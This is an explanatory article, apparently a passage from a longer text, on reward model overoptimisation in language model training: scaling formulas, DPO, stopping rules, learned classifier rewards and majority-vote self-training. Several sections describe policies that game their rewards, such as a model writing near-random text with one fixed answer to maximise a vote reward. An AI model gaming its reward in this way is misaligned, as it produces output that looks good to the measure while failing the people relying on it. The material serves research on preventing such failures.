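| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
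| 3,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as the sample grows, because adding to a sample can't lower its maximum. The gold score fluctuates on a single prompt, and a clear pattern appears only in the average over many prompts.

### Two curves and their peaks

That average rises, levels off and then falls. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold score R:

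best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a determines how much optimisation helps at first, and b how quickly the benefit wears off. The researchers chose both formulas because they fitted well, without deriving them from a theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

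Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n the derivative is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at

d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b).

(A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the position of the maximum.) For reinforcement learning the derivative is a − b·log d − b, and the peak lies at

d = exp(a/b − 1), with a height of b·exp(a/b − 1).

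With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n selection peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5. Under the formulas, all the improvement is gone at twice the peak's d for best-of-n and at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak's d for reinforcement learning. In KL divergence, that is four times and about 7.4 times the value at the peak.

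Both formulas describe only the gold score. Gao and colleagues also looked for a formula for the proxy score, but found none that fitted well enough to extrapolate. A developer could therefore use the curves to predict when the true reward will start to fall, but not how large the gap between the proxy and true rewards will be by then.

### What moves the peak

A larger reward model delays the decline. In reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient a fit proxies of every size, while b shrank steadily as the proxy grew. Because b appears in an exponent, a small reduction in b can move the peak a lot. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3.

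More preference data also raised the gold score, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. New data helped more than repeating the same data. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons brought it to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 reached 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reached 0.655. Larger models did not need noticeably less data to pass the 2,000-comparison threshold, which surprised the researchers. This contradicted other results at OpenAI, and they warned that it might be an artefact of their setup.

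A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not change the gold score at that divergence. For the gold score, the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended heavily on their training settings, so it is weak evidence against penalties in general.

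They also worked out what the formula implies for developers who retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons during the run. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same in every round, the total gold score is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

which exceeds the score of a single long round by b·d·log k. The advantage cannot grow forever, because the formula fails at very short distances, and the researchers did not test the prediction.

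Gao and colleagues' formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n selection has since needed correcting. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence is at most the average of log[(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p], where p is the probability that the starting policy gives the selected answer. When every answer is very unlikely, as with long free-form text, this bound is close to log n, and their formula is accurate. When answers are short, their formula can be far too high. If a prompt has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000.

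### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a policy on preference data without building a reward model first. The best-known way is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt.

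The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences in reward, so the constant cancels. DPO can therefore use the policy as its own reward model, replacing the reward with the policy's log-probabilities and adjusting the policy until it predicts the recorded choices.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump-shaped curve even without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β each. In place of a gold score, they recorded how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell. With a loose KL constraint, many runs reached their best win rate a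 quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse.

The smallest model deteriorated soonest and drifted furthest from its starting point. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't show which of the two formulas describes it.

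A policy can go wrong even if it trains only on recorded comparisons and never queries a reward model about new text. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons cover a tiny share of possible answers and leave the rest of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives the first two equal probability, provided the starting policy did too. The policy could give each of them 0.5, or it could give each 0.005 and put 0.99 on the third answer, which nobody judged. In a small simulated environment, all three algorithms moved probability towards sequences that were absent from the data.

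### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer trains the reward model on M comparisons and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

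√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With little data, extra optimisation is wasted, and with little optimisation, extra data is.

This result follows from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The policy receives the comparisons and then picks one of the relevant answers.

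One half of the proof bounds the gain from a divergence of K. A standard inequality between averages under two distributions shows that, for every t > 0, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K). Intuitively, picking the best of n answers produces a divergence of about log n, so a divergence of K corresponds to picking the best of roughly e^K answers. The best of e^K normal draws lies about √(2K) standard deviations above the mean.

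The other half limits how much the policy can gain from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM, and its gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). If every answer were relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this limit from 3.8σ to only 5.2σ.

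Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these limits. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which ranks them all with at most M comparisons. The policy then randomly draws about e^K of the relevant answers, if there are that many, and picks the highest-ranked. With large budgets, its gain is about σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))), which is below the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. The gain has the same form when the labels contain random errors, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and the errors, which are redrawn each time, average out in its share of wins.

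The practical advice is to let K grow in proportion to log(pM). Ten times as much data then justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. In best-of-n selection, where the divergence is about log n − 1, that increase means choosing among ten times as many answers.

This theory explains where the gains stop, but not why the true reward falls. Its proxy is the exact expected true reward given the comparisons, so any policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, however hard the policy optimises the proxy. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from differences between trained reward models and this ideal proxy.

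Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters from the Llama family and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they found the n at which best-of-n selection had the highest average gold score. Among the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Over this range of data, √(log M) and log M are almost straight-line functions of each other, so results from ten reward models barely distinguish the two fits. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √(log M) over log M.

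For the noisy-label runs, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6 percent of the labels. The fit for the smallest proxy fell to 95.1 percent, and plain log M did slightly better at 95.4 percent. Slow, roughly logarithmic growth in M is therefore well supported, but the exact square root is less certain. The close fit from 600 comparisons upwards is also hard to reconcile with the threshold of 2,000 that Gao and colleagues reported.

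The design has other limits. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the amount of data and the variety of prompts grew together. They fitted the height of the peak but not the K at which it occurs, so the advice about K rests mostly on the theory. They also selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy.

### Predicting the gap before training

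Developers can measure a reward model's error on held-out data before training a policy on it, but a low average error does little to guarantee that the model is safe to train on. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 held-out answers exactly but gives the remaining one 1.2 when its true reward is 0.2. The average error is only 0.001, but a policy that fully optimises the proxy will always give the overrated answer. If the best answer has a true reward of 0.9, the policy loses 0.7 on every prompt of this kind, which is 700 times the average error.

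Benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. They define a prompt's reward variance as the variance in reward across the current policy's answers to it. When this variance is low, the answers get almost the same reward, so the gradient nearly vanishes. They prove that the time needed for any given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles this minimum.

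In their experiments, the reward model ArmoRM again serves as the true reward. They trained five proxies, each on a different mix of comparisons between the policy's own answers and comparisons between answers from a public dataset. They built a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores, which preserved their ranking but shrank the differences between them. After putting all rewards on the same scale, they measured the following values for a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters.

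| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on the public dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to raise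 the gold reward slowly, so the negative correlations may not hold in general.

Among the trained proxies, the one trained only on the public dataset was the most accurate on that dataset, so a benchmark of that kind would have ranked it first. But it was the least accurate on the policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

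High variance isn't enough either, because errors add to it as much as real differences in quality do. In a further experiment with four publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every policy and the steepest rise in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, and the rise did not carry over to the gold reward. The best reward model differed between policies, so no single ranking of reward models can predict the outcome for every policy. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar problem in DPO and SLiC, where the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward had little or no relation to the policy's win rate.

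### Why the true reward turns down, and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the hump geometrically for environments with a finite number of states and actions. The paper describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Expected return is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so each reward function has a direction in which return rises fastest. The angle between the directions for the proxy and the true reward measures how far apart the two rewards are.

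A small example shows how the hump arises. Suppose an agent meets two situations equally often and can either act or wait in each. It acts with probability x in the first and y in the second, so each policy is a point (x, y) in the unit square. Let the true return be x − 0.4y and the proxy return x + 0.5y. The proxy correctly rewards acting in the first situation but also rewards it in the second, where acting lowers the true return. The directions in which the two returns increase fastest are 48 degrees apart.

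The agent starts in the middle of the square, at x = y = 0.5, where its true return is 0.3. It moves in the proxy's direction, raising x twice as fast as y, until it reaches the edge at x = 1 and y = 0.75. By then the true return has risen to 0.7, because the gain in the first situation outweighs the loss in the second. Since x can't go any higher, the agent can only raise the proxy further by increasing y, which the proxy wrongly rewards. By the time y reaches 1, the true return has dropped to 0.6. In general, the agent first collects the gains that the proxy and true reward agree on. Each time it reaches another face of the solid, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward.

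The geometry also leads to a stopping rule. Suppose a developer knows only that the true reward's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the true reward might be at an angle of φ + θ to the movement. Once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the true return could be falling. This happens when cos φ < sin θ. Training should therefore stop as soon as

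(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · L,

where L is the gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.) In the example L is 1.12, so for θ = 48 degrees the threshold is 0.84. The first stretch gains 1.12 per unit of distance and the second only 0.5, so the rule stops the agent at the edge, where the true return is highest.

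The stopping rule can also stop the agent too early. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, the rule would still have stopped the agent at a return of 1.375 when 1.5 was available. Karwowski and colleagues measured this loss in small artificial environments, including grids, random transition tables and trees, with randomly drawn true rewards and proxies at various angles to them. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards and is weak evidence of how often real systems fail. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

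The rule would be difficult to apply to a language model, because the developer would need a reliable upper limit on θ and an estimate of how often the policy visits each of an enormous number of states. If the true angle is larger than assumed, the rule may give no protection. A more practical approach is to save the policy at intervals, score each saved version with the best available measure, and keep the one that scores highest. Because many of Rafailov and colleagues' runs peaked early, the developer should save the first versions well before the end of the first pass through the data. The developer should then check the choice on new prompts, since the highest of many noisy scores overstates the true reward, as the regression formula predicts.

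### How far to trust the measures

Stopping at the peak of a gold score helps only if the gold score can be trusted. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model gave its highest score in the series, 0.55, to "a pothole", the wrong answer produced at n = 30,000. It gave the correct answer, "a sponge", 0.48. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only the mismatch between the proxy and its labels. It does not measure the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

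Errors that the two models share are the hardest to detect. The proxy score is U = V + s + u and the gold score is G = V + s + g, where V is the true reward, s is the shared error, and u and g are the errors specific to each model. The measured gap is U − G = u − g, but the true gap is U − V = s + u. If both models overrate confident answers by 0.3 and the proxy adds another 0.1, the measured gap is 0.1 when the true gap is 0.4. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels will inevitably learn some of its errors. Using a gold model from a different family, as Aouad and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this, because the labels still contain those errors.

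A judge model such as GPT-4 can share a bias with the people who labelled the training data, even though it did no labelling itself. A likely example is a preference for long answers, which DPO is known to amplify when it is present in the data. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO with a length correction. It had higher win rates once they adjusted the comparison for length, but did worse than ordinary DPO under tight KL constraints. The correction did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Which method looks better can therefore depend on how the judge treats length. Tasks with an exact check, such as maths problems with known answers, avoid much of this problem.

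Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL divergence, the horizontal axis, to compare how hard different methods optimise. At the same divergence, best-of-n selection has gone much further than reinforcement learning, both in raising the gold score and in overoptimising. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

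All these measurements follow a single run, so they can't show how the policy would have fared with a better reward. The oracle gap measures this by comparing the run with a matching one trained on a near-perfect reward. The gap can be negative. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, some policies trained on a proxy had a higher gold reward after the first couple of passes than a policy trained on the gold reward itself, because the proxy's greater variance let them learn faster. With longer training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

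## Reward models trained alongside the agent

Gao and colleagues finished training each proxy reward model before optimising a policy against it, so its errors stayed the same during optimisation. When a reward model learns alongside the agent, its errors change with every update, and the agent's behaviour determines which examples the reward model learns from. Li and colleagues analyse this arrangement and propose a reward function that makes the errors less harmful.

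At the start of an episode, the environment draws a label y with probability p(y), such as the digit in the cluttered-image task. The agent's actions produce a trajectory, which in the image task is the series of patches it uncovers. A classifier uses the trajectory to assign a probability q to the correct label, and q determines the reward. The agent learns from the reward, and the classifier learns from the trajectory and the correct label.

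Early in training, the agent and the classifier slow each other's learning. The untrained agent looks mostly at background and clutter, so the classifier gets examples that don't show enough to identify the digit. The classifier is also untrained, so its probabilities are unreliable even when the agent finds the digit, and the agent gets little credit for looking in the right place.

### Why a logarithm magnifies small errors

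The usual reward in this setting is

log q − log p(y).

The reward is zero when q equals the prior probability p(y). With ten equally likely digits, it reaches log 10, or about 2.3, when the classifier is certain of the correct digit. With an ideal classifier, the average reward equals the mutual information between label and trajectory, which measures how much the trajectory reveals about the label.

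Write p* for the probability that an ideal classifier would give the correct label after seeing the same trajectory, and δ = q − p* for the real classifier's error. Li and colleagues replace the logarithm with any increasing function g and expand the resulting reward error to second order:

g(p* + δ) − g(p*) ≈ g′(p*)·δ + ½·g″(p*)·δ².

If δ averages zero, only the second term contributes to the average reward error. For the logarithm, g′ = 1/p* and g″ = −1/p*². If δ is also distributed symmetrically, this gives

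average error ≈ −E[δ²] / (2p*²)

variance ≈ Var(δ)/p*² + Var(δ²)/(4p*⁴).

Both grow rapidly as p* approaches zero, and p* tends to be small early in training, when trajectories contain little information. The linear reward q − p(y) has g′ = 1 and g″ = 0. Its average error is therefore zero and its variance is just Var(δ), whatever the value of p*. (BiMI, a later bonus reward for tasks with rare success, reuses this linear form.)

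Suppose p* is 0.1 and the classifier's error is +0.05 or −0.05 with equal probability. The logarithmic reward is then off by log 1.5 = 0.41 or log 0.5 = −0.69, which averages −0.14 (the second-order formula gives −0.125). The linear reward is off by 0.05 or −0.05, which averages zero.

The two rewards have different ranges, so their noise should be compared relative to those ranges. With ten labels, moving from the prior to certainty raises the logarithmic reward by 2.3 and the linear reward by 0.9. At low p*, the standard deviation of the error is 24 percent of this range for the logarithmic reward and 6 percent for the linear reward. At p* = 0.9, it is 2 percent for the logarithmic reward and still 6 percent for the linear reward. The linear reward is less noisy only while p* is below about 0.4, but that covers the early stage of training, when noise is most harmful.

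The logarithm's bias also grows with the classifier's error, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar trajectories. If the error in the example were ±0.01 instead of ±0.05, the average reward error would be only −0.005. An unfamiliar trajectory can therefore earn a lower average reward than an equally informative familiar one, which discourages the agent from trying new trajectories.

Replacing the logarithm with a linear reward reduces noise, but it can also change which policy is best. Suppose one policy always produces trajectories with p* = 0.5, while another produces p* = 0.99 half the time and 0.05 the other half. The average of log p* is −0.69 for the first and −1.50 for the second, so the first is better under the logarithmic reward. The average of p* is 0.50 for the first and 0.52 for the second, so the second is slightly better under the linear reward. Both rewards are highest for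 a policy that always makes the label certain, so the best policy can differ only when no policy can do that.

### What clipping adds

A trajectory should usually make its own label more probable, so an ideal classifier would rarely give the correct label less than its prior probability. If the real classifier does, Li and colleagues assume that it is mistaken and raise q to the prior. This gives the clipped linear reward,

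max(q − p(y), 0).

Clipping brings back a bias, this time upwards. Suppose the prior in the example is also 0.1, so the trajectory gives no information about the label and should get no reward. The clipped reward is 0.05 when q is 0.15 and 0 when q is 0.05, so the trajectory gets 0.025 on average. This figure is calculated from the formula, and Li and colleagues don't report it. The average reward increases with the classifier's error. It would be only 0.005 for an error of ±0.01 and 0.045 for ±0.09. A clipped linear reward therefore gives the agent a small reward for producing trajectories that the classifier judges erratically. This may help the agent explore, but it isn't progress on the task.

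A clipped logarithm over-rewards the same uninformative trajectory more than the linear form does. It would give that trajectory an average reward of 0.20, or 9 percent of the logarithm's range, compared with 3 percent for the linear form. This affects how to interpret the experiments, because the main comparisons are between the clipped linear reward and a clipped logarithm, to which the formula for downward bias no longer applies exactly.

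### The oracle gap in practice

In their "reward hacking" experiment, Li and colleagues measured the harm from the classifier's errors by using a frozen, already converged classifier to reward a new agent from the first step. They ran the experiment on the digit task with the logarithmic reward, the clipped linear reward and an accuracy reward, which is 1 if the classifier's top prediction is correct and 0 otherwise.

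All three rewards led to similar learning curves with the frozen classifier. When the classifier was still in training, the clipped linear reward stayed much closer to its oracle curve than the other two did to theirs. Its advantage therefore seems to come from handling classifier errors better, since it did no better than the others when the classifier was good.

A reward function can also suppress too much. Li and colleagues tried g(q) = q⁶, which maps every q between 0 and 0.5 to below 0.02. Errors in that range almost disappear, but so do the differences between useless and mediocre trajectories. Of the functions they tested, this one and the logarithm performed worst, while nearly linear functions performed well.

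However, the oracle is only a stand-in, so the oracle gap leaves out any errors the oracle shares with the classifier being trained. Li and colleagues also ran this comparison on only one of their three tasks.

They used the same stand-in to test the assumption that the errors are symmetric and average zero. At four points in training, they compared the two classifiers' probabilities on 1,000 test samples. The average difference was close to zero, and the distribution was nearly symmetric except at the very start. But the assumption requires the errors to average zero for each trajectory separately, which can't be checked from a distribution pooled over many samples.

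### Three tasks and a rival method

Li and colleagues compared the reward functions on three tasks, with three random seeds for each.

| Task | Labels | What the agent does | Performance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | 10 | Moves a 4 × 4 pixel window over a 60 × 60 image | Accuracy |
| Skill discovery | 128 | Walks through four rooms to a place that reveals its label | Number of distinguishable skills |
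| Object counting | 7 | Steers a humanoid robot round a table to see hidden objects | Accuracy |

The agent trained on the clipped linear reward learned fastest and reached the highest final accuracy on digit recognition and object counting. In some object-counting examples, the agent trained on the logarithmic reward stopped looking too early, and the agent trained on the accuracy reward did not move at all.

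The advantage was largest in skill discovery, where the agent receives a random label at the start of each episode and has to end up somewhere that lets the classifier infer the label. Each label comes to stand for the skill of reaching a particular place. With 128 labels, the prior is below 0.01, so p* is often tiny, and the logarithm magnifies errors most when p* is small.

Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a remedy for this task in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*. They point out that when an agent reaches a new place, the classifier has no data from there and predicts badly, so the agent gets little reward even if the place would make an excellent new skill. They call this pessimistic exploration. The reward is low whether the classifier is unsure because two skills lead to the same place, which is a flaw in the policy, or because it has seen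 too few examples, which more visits would fix.

Their method, DISDAIN, separates the two cases by training several classifiers and paying the agent a bonus for their disagreement:

bonus = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose two classifiers choose between two labels. If both give each label a probability of 0.5, the average prediction is as uncertain as each individual one, and the bonus is zero. If one classifier is certain of the first label and the other of the second, the average prediction is again 0.5 for each label, with an entropy of 0.69, but the individual entropies are zero. The bonus is then 0.69. As the agent revisits a place, the classifiers learn to agree about it and the bonus fades.

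Strouse and colleagues reported that DISDAIN improved skill learning in the four rooms and across 57 Atari games. In the four rooms, an agent trained with Li and colleagues' clipped linear reward learned almost the same number of skills as one trained with DISDAIN, without an ensemble or a bonus weight to tune. Li and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on Atari.

Both papers compute the number of skills from the classifier's own output, as 2 raised to the average logarithmic reward in bits. A bad classifier can make this count too low but not too high, because the average logarithmic reward cannot exceed the true mutual information. If anything, the measure favours agents trained on the logarithmic reward, but they still learned far fewer skills.

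Clipping accounted for much of the linear reward's success in skill discovery, adding about 23 skills. It raised digit accuracy by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points and made almost no difference to object counting. The large effect on skill discovery is surprising because the unclipped linear reward can never fall below −1/128. Perhaps even a tiny penalty keeps an agent away from unfamiliar places when nearly all its rewards are close to zero.

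### Why less noise need not mean less exploitation

The linear reward removes the second-order term of the error but leaves the first-order term, g′(p*)·E[δ]. If the classifier consistently gives a kind of trajectory 0.6 when an ideal classifier would give 0.1, the linear reward is 0.5 too high, and the agent can exploit that error.

Overconfidence can make the linear reward easier to exploit than the logarithmic one. Suppose a trajectory has two possible labels, with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A well-calibrated classifier assigns them those probabilities, so its probability for the correct label averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. An overconfident classifier that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 averages 0.60, because the label it favors is correct more often than not. An agent trained on the linear reward therefore gets more reward by finding trajectories that make the classifier overconfident.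 Under the logarithmic reward it would get less, because the average log probability of the correct label falls from −0.67 to −1.85.

In the three tasks, the training loop provides some protection against reward hacking. If the agent finds a patch of clutter that the classifier mistakes for a seven, the classifier soon trains on that patch with the correct label. This works only if the agent cannot influence the labels and the classifier learns quickly enough to keep up with the agent.

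Li and colleagues studied only rewards based on classification and left language models to future work. Related rewards for language models use the model as its own classifier. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward depends on the probability it then gives to a reference answer. *RLPR* (2025) bases the reward on the probability of each token in the reference answer. Multiplying these probabilities into a sequence likelihood gave a high-variance reward that was too sensitive to small changes such as synonyms, even after normalising for length.

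A log-probability can be a better reward than a bounded probability, though. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), log-probability rewards matched the success rate of ordinary pass-or-fail rewards on maths problems. On long proofs they matched supervised fine-tuning, while other probability-based rewards fell well below it. This is plausibly because the probability of a long text is close to zero however good the reasoning is. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁹, and at 0.8 per token it has about 10⁻²⁰. A reward proportional to the probability would be almost the same for both texts, but the natural logarithms are about −21 and −45.

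### Language models that vote on their own answers

A language model can also supply its own labels. It writes several solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Solutions with this answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Developers need no answer key, but the reward changes whenever the policy does, and an error the model makes often can be rewarded as correct.

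In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way, with 32 solutions per problem. They measured its accuracy on three sets of competition problems that it had not trained on. When the training problems came from the MATH and AIME collections, the model reached about the same peak accuracy as a model trained on correct answers. When they came from the harder DAPO collection of 17,398 problems, it improved at a similar rate to the model trained on correct answers at first, but after 400 to 600 steps its accuracy peaked and then collapsed, while the other model continued to improve.

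As accuracy collapsed, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting policy both rose sharply. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. A policy that always gives the same answer matches the majority vote every time, so it earns the full reward. Longer training on MATH also ended in a collapse.

Even without this extreme behaviour, training on the vote can reinforce a wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves in a simplified setting that this training raises the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1. If a model in this setting initially gives a wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right one 35 percent, it will end up always giving the wrong one.

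The collapse doesn't always destroy the model's reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained on majority votes performed about as well on coding and general-knowledge tests after a collapse as before it. The models had probably learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the box that marks the final result while leaving the reasoning before it largely intact. Shafayat and colleagues saw near-random text instead, so the damage seems to vary between runs.

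### Which models collapse, and when

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, including votes and measures of confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. When it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and tuning the method did not prevent the decline.

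Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also found large differences between models. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pre-training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science problems, then collapsed after 500 steps. A self-certainty reward, which rises with the model's confidence in its next-token predictions, led to collapse in every setting. Llama-3.2-3B could benefit from majority voting after supervised training on worked-out reasoning, especially when it also had further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

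Accuracy is less likely to collapse when the training dataset is small. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without a collapse, although its solutions to nearly every problem eventually agreed on a single answer. Once all solutions to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing more from that problem. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the model's solutions still disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem is one way to raise the reward on all of them. A study by He and colleagues likewise found that training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when all the model's initial majority answers were wrong.

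Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies on DAPO:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate with correct answers to just 1 percent of the problems.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing those with the clearest majority required no answer key, and the model improved over three passes without collapsing.
- They took all the votes from the original model before training and kept these labels fixed. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to that with updated votes.

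### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

Training on votes works surprisingly well, given that the vote only reflects what the model already tends to answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by noting that each update adds up the gradients from all the problems in a batch. In their measurements, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect unless the errors on many problems push the model in the same direction.

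Label errors can partly cancel across a batch, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each problem contributes 1 unit in a shared, useful direction, and a quarter of the problems have wrong labels, each of which adds an error of 5 units in a random direction. With 16 problems, the useful contributions add up to 16 and the four errors to about 5 × √4 = 10. With 256 problems, the useful sum is 256 and the 64 errors add up to only about 5 × √64 = 40. If all 64 errors pointed the same way, they would add up to 320 and outweigh the useful signal, and a larger batch would not help.

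Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by scoring the same responses with different rewards. For each reward, they estimated the cosine between its average update and the average update from correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, although sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Cosine with the correct update |
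|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, flipped by a length rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, flipped by a length rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Off-the-shelf reward model | not defined | 0.98 |
| Response length | not defined | −0.42 |

The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses. At the same error rate as random flips, it turned the update far from the correct direction, because its errors favored short responses on every problem. This is direct evidence that errors tied to a habit do more harm than equally frequent errors without a common pattern. Wrong votes did little to misdirect the update because they were mostly specific to single problems.

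Training on correct answers still improved accuracy more than training on majority votes. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 500 held-out maths problems, taking the majority answer of 64 samples. Accuracy rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent after 20 steps of majority-vote training, but to 84.5 percent with correct answers. Over nine steps, the voting errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would, which suggests that errors at different steps had a small component in common.

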